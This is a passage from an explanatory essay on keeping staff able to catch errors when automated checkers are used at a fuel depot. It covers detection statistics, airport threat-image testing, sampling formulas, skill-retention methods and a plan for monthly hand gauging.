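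The two error rates combine into d′, the measure of detection in Gan and Gan's model:

d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. A worker who finds 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound records scores 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A worker who guesses scores zero, no matter how many records they flag.

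The table shows how four imaginary workers might do. The last column covers only planted faults that the software has passed as sound.

| Worker | Faults found without software | False alarms without software | d′ without software | Faults found after the software passed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 88% |
| Defers to the software | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 40% |
| Has lost the skill | 45% | 20% | 0.7 | 40% |
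| Afraid of raising false alarms | 60% | 0.5% | 2.8 | 58% |

With the software on, the worker who defers to it and the worker who has lost the skill both find 40% of these faults. With it off, the worker who defers finds twice as many as the worker who has lost the skill. More practice would help only the worker who has lost the skill. The worker who defers might do better if they had to write down their own reading before seeing the screen. The worker who fears false alarms can tell good records from bad almost as well as the best worker, and probably needs a manager who is more patient with false alarms.

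The manager should also test the software alone on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's model, d′² measures the amount of evidence, so the d′² of people using the software should equal their own d′² plus the software's. If it is lower, people may be relying on the same evidence as the software or not making full use of its output. This sum works only if the software reports a graded score, because a pass or fail result discards information. Repeating the software's test on new cases can also reveal a silent failure, because the software's d′ will fall.

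If a person finds half of the faults and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′. That is precise enough to distinguish the workers in the table who score 2.9 and 0.7, but not to show a gradual decline from one test to the next. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, and sound records are easy to find.

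Planted faults measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so the set should include out-of-date tank tables as well as misread gauges.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports already plant faults in screeners' everyday work. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by psychologist Donald Broadbent about industrial inspectors and people who monitor radar.

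Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to score a screener reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. If one set of images has reliability r, a set k times as large has

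reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise it to about 0.82. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for scores that have consequences for individuals. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener had seen in that time. The test distinguished less well between screeners by then because the average screener was finding more than 90% of the images. Screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

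Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they detected real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items that people tried to carry through security. For a screener with an average chance of success, a planted-image score one standard deviation higher would be associated with a rise in that chance from 79% to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener will catch 90% of bombs.

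Some planted images are easy to spot because they look wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that about one image in six had this flaw. They estimated that without it the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This difference is small enough that the test is still useful.

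Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm figures, which is a more serious gap for the depot's purposes. The system counted rejected bags, but screeners reject many for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. The X-ray machines in the study also had no automatic explosives detection, so the results don't show whether screeners would catch a machine's mistakes.

The depot can't copy the airport's numbers either. Planting 100 faults per worker every six months would mean about four a week for each worker, and the staff would soon spend more time on planted faults than on their real work with diesel. A small site has to rely more on case files or a simulator and judge its staff as a group.

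### How many items to check by hand

Suppose that 2% of the depot's loading records are wrong, and workers compare randomly chosen records with independent evidence. The chance that n records include no errors is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. So a sample of 149 records has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Meeting an error is not the same as recognising it. If inspectors recognise only half of the errors in front of them, each check has a 1% chance of success instead of 2%, and they need 299 checks. In general,

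number of checks = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − error rate × share recognised)

rounded up to the next whole number.

| Share of errors that inspectors recognise | Checks needed when 2% of records are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 80% | 186 |
| 50% | 299 |
| 20% | 748 |

A depot that lets its inspectors' skill fade therefore has to pay for more inspections or accept less certainty, and it may not realise which it has done. After 149 checks that find no errors, a manager might conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the records are wrong. If the inspectors recognise only half of the errors, the true limit is about 4%.

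The calculation assumes that errors occur independently across records, as typing mistakes do, but a faulty gauge affects every reading from its tank. Workers could check thousands of readings from seven tanks with working gauges and learn nothing about the eighth. The depot has only eight tanks, so it should dip them all.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

If the software stops and nobody is ready to replace it, the depot can start training people, but they can't help until they have learned the work. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation must already have to last until then. In their example, the organisation needs a capability of 1 throughout, loses 10% of its capability each period, and waits four periods before new training takes effect.

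Training that begins in period 0 starts to help in period 4, so existing staff must cover periods 0 to 3. Capability falls three times over those four periods, once between each period and the next.

| Periods since the software stopped | Capability if it starts at 1 | Capability if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

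The starting stock must therefore be 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. If L is the number of periods before training counts and q is the share of capability that survives each period, the general rule is

starting capability = required capability ÷ q^(L − 1)

Training already under way reduces the requirement. If a trainee will add 0.2 in period 1, the organisation can start with about 1.15. It can also start with less if the interruption will be short, or if doing the work by hand restores some skill. The rule assumes neither will happen.

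Capability here is measured in d′² rather than headcount. To find 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, staff need a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, which gives a d′² of 8.56. Gan and Gan subtract 0.25 for what people without special training can do, leaving a required capability of 8.31. With the same losses and training time as above, the organisation would have to start with a capability of about 11.4.

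### A floor for unaided detection

Gan and Gan suggest setting the required level as a detection floor, the minimum share of errors that staff must be able to find at any time if the checker fails. This may not be the level that saves the most money on average, but it can be set without estimating how often a rare failure will happen.

In their illustration, a floor of 50% raises the organisation's cost per period with the strongest checker by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. The strongest checker is still the cheapest choice. From the same starting stock of skill, the cost is 1.203 with the intermediate checker and 1.835 with the weakest. These costs include practice, training and the harm from missed errors, but not the price of the checker. The model therefore gives no reason to refuse better software, but it does give a reason to spend some of the savings on people.

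A stricter floor requires much more skill. Finding 99% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate would take a capability of 15.5, more than six times the capability required for a 50% floor.

An organisation needs less skill to get through an interruption if it temporarily accepts more false alarms, because staff who report smaller discrepancies also catch more subtle errors. In the illustration, the organisation with the strongest checker finds 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with the same staff, if it lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when that checker first stops.

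This also leads to more wasted investigation. If the depot's staff judged each of its 200 weekly tanker loads, they would hold up about 40 sound loads a week instead of 10. The depot might tolerate that for a fortnight but not for a year. In the extreme case, stopping all loading would let no errors through but would delay every customer.

### Ways to keep the skill

The depot has several ways to keep people in practice. Staff can do scheduled manual work, where they do the job by hand for a time without the software. They can also do parallel hand checks, leaving the software running and comparing its answers with their own.

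| Method | Evidence | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | Experiments with novices, and studies of pilots' recent practice | Staff time and slower work | Most sessions contain no fault to diagnose |
| Simulators | Small trials in industry, stronger results in medicine | Building the simulator and keeping it up to date | People practise only the faults that its designers imagined |
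| Rotation between screen work and fieldwork | Indirect, from the value of recent practice | Training more people | Each person may get too little practice |
| Parallel hand checks | Existing practice in oil measurement, with no measured effect on skill | Staff time | Workers face physical danger |
| Apprenticeships that overlap with retirements | Interviews and case histories | Two wages for one job | The apprentice may leave |
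| Retained retirees | A few emergencies, such as Norsk Hydro's | A modest retainer | Their skill and knowledge of the plant go out of date |

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, some of the students had a half-hour refresher. When all the students tried again in the third week, those without a refresher made 53% to 67% of the possible mistakes, depending on the version of the task, while those who had practised made 26% to 35%.

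Other students spent their half-hour either on a single start-up under test conditions or on written exercises about the procedure. Both groups made more mistakes on average than those who practised, although the differences were not always statistically significant. The students who practised also had four attempts and a manual, so they may have done better because they repeated the procedure more. Still, a yearly test alone may not keep people in practice. The experiment covered only novices and a gap of a few weeks, so it can't show how often an experienced gauger needs a refresher.

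Simulators let people practice for situations that are dangerous or rare. *What should I do now?* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after refresher training in virtual reality. In medicine, Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A depot's simulator could be as simple as a set of old records with faults added. It would train people to interpret readings, but they would still have to learn to use the tape on a real tank.

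Parallel hand checks keep the physical skill in use and can also find real faults. The depot needs conditions much like those set by the US Bureau of Land Management, which oversees oil production on federal land. The bureau's *Conditions of Approval for the use of Automatic Tank Gauging (ATG) Systems* require operators to check that an automatic gauge is accurate to within a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) at least once a month or before sales, whichever is later, and to keep a log of the manual and automatic readings. By that standard, the gauge on Tank 4 would have failed its first check. *OGC Level 2 Training Handbook*, a course book on oil measurement, adds that the monthly check should take place at a randomly chosen level. Varying the level is useful because a gauge can be right at one height and wrong at another.

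The best argument against hand checks is the danger to workers. Emerson, which has an interest because it sells automatic gauges, cites US safety agencies that identified nine worker deaths linked to manual tank gauging and sampling between 2010 and 2014. Crude oil usually gives off more dangerous vapour than diesel, so the risk at the diesel depot is probably lower. But the deaths are still a good reason to dip tanks monthly instead of daily, with a gas monitor and a second person present.

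Rotation can protect the depot against the loss of one expert, but it gives each person less practice. If workers dip eight tanks a month in total, each person dips 24 a year when four people share the work equally, and eight when 12 do.

Apprentices need time with experts as well as with the equipment. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, Weinschenk (2026) describes data centres that use AI to train newcomers quickly for narrow tasks and leave the difficult problems to a few experts. The newcomers then spend less time with the people who understand the whole site. She recommends running manual drills for everyone and having junior staff help write procedures. Her advice draws on interviews and research from other industries, not on a trial of these measures.

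She also reports that some data centre staff focused so much on scanning QR codes during their rounds that they overlooked visible leaks of fuel and coolant. If a depot sent its apprentices round the tanks with a scanner, it could fill its training log even if they learned little.

If the depot expects retirees to take over in an emergency, it has to bring them in for regular practice and test them like everyone else.

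### A plan for the depot

The depot mainly wants to find, within about a month, any gauge that reads at least 20 mm too high or too low, like the one on Tank 4. It also wants to find, within a year, any meter or tank table that is wrong by 1%.

Workers check the gauges independently, using a calibrated tape and without having seen the screen. Once a month, two workers dip all eight tanks at their current levels. Each writes down a reading before comparing it with the other's or with the gauge. If both readings differ from the gauge by more than 10 mm in the same direction, a technician recalibrates the gauge. If only one does, the workers dip the tank again.

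Once a year, an outside firm runs a known volume of fuel through the meters and uses a calibrated meter to check the tank tables. The depot also has a tank's table checked whenever someone alters the tank. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) required the same for tanks used to sell oil from US federal land, including when a dent changed a tank's capacity.

Each round needs two qualified people, but the depot needs more than two on its staff. Suppose it takes a year to train a replacement, and each person has a 15% chance of leaving or falling seriously ill in that year.

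| Qualified people at the start | Chance of having fewer than two within a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 1% |

The depot decides on four gaugers. If they take turns in pairs, each dips 48 tanks a year. The depot also sets its own minimum of eight tanks a quarter to keep them in practice, and anyone who falls short does the next round under supervision. The two current gaugers don't count towards the four, because both retire next year. They will teach the others after an outside inspector has helped them get back into practice.

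The depot tests everyone every six months. The meta-analysis of procedural skills suggests that, without practice, people can lose half the accuracy they gained in training in about that time. In the first part of the test, each worker dips the eight tanks with the screens covered, and an inspector measures them too. The depot squares the eight differences between the worker's and inspector's measurements, averages the squares and takes the square root. A worker passes if the result is below 5 mm.

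This short test works because it records the size of each error, not just whether the worker found a fault. If the inspector's readings are accurate and the worker's errors follow a normal distribution, a worker with a typical error of 3 mm will pass more than 99% of the time, while one with a typical error of 10 mm will pass about 2% of the time.

A worker who takes good tape readings may still be unable to diagnose a fault, so each worker also judges 20 new case files, half of them with planted faults. After two years, four workers will have judged 320 cases between them, which is enough to roughly estimate the group's miss and false-alarm rates, but not any one worker's.

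Once a quarter, the manager also shifts the displayed level of one tank by 20 mm without telling the staff who do the round. A supervisor keeps the true reading, and the overfill alarm stays connected to an independent sensor. This tests whether staff notice the discrepancy and whether they act on it. The results build up slowly, so even if staff catch all 12 faults in three years, the depot can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 22% of such faults.

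The gaugers can retire on the planned date only if four newcomers have passed both parts of the six-monthly test. If fewer than four have passed, the depot offers one of the gaugers part-time work, or pays an outside inspector to do the monthly round, until four have.

The depot may later want to stop dipping tanks altogether. It could fit a second type of gauge in every tank, have a different technician set it from a separate reference mark, and run both gauges alongside the hand checks for a year. In that time, technicians would shift one gauge or the other by 20 mm on 59 occasions. As in the test of the AI checker, comparing the gauges would have to reveal all 59 shifts.

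Someone would still have to measure the tank when the two gauges disagreed. The depot should therefore keep its monthly hand checks until the new comparison has passed, an outside inspector has agreed to come within a day, and the manager has shown that loading can safely stop during the wait.
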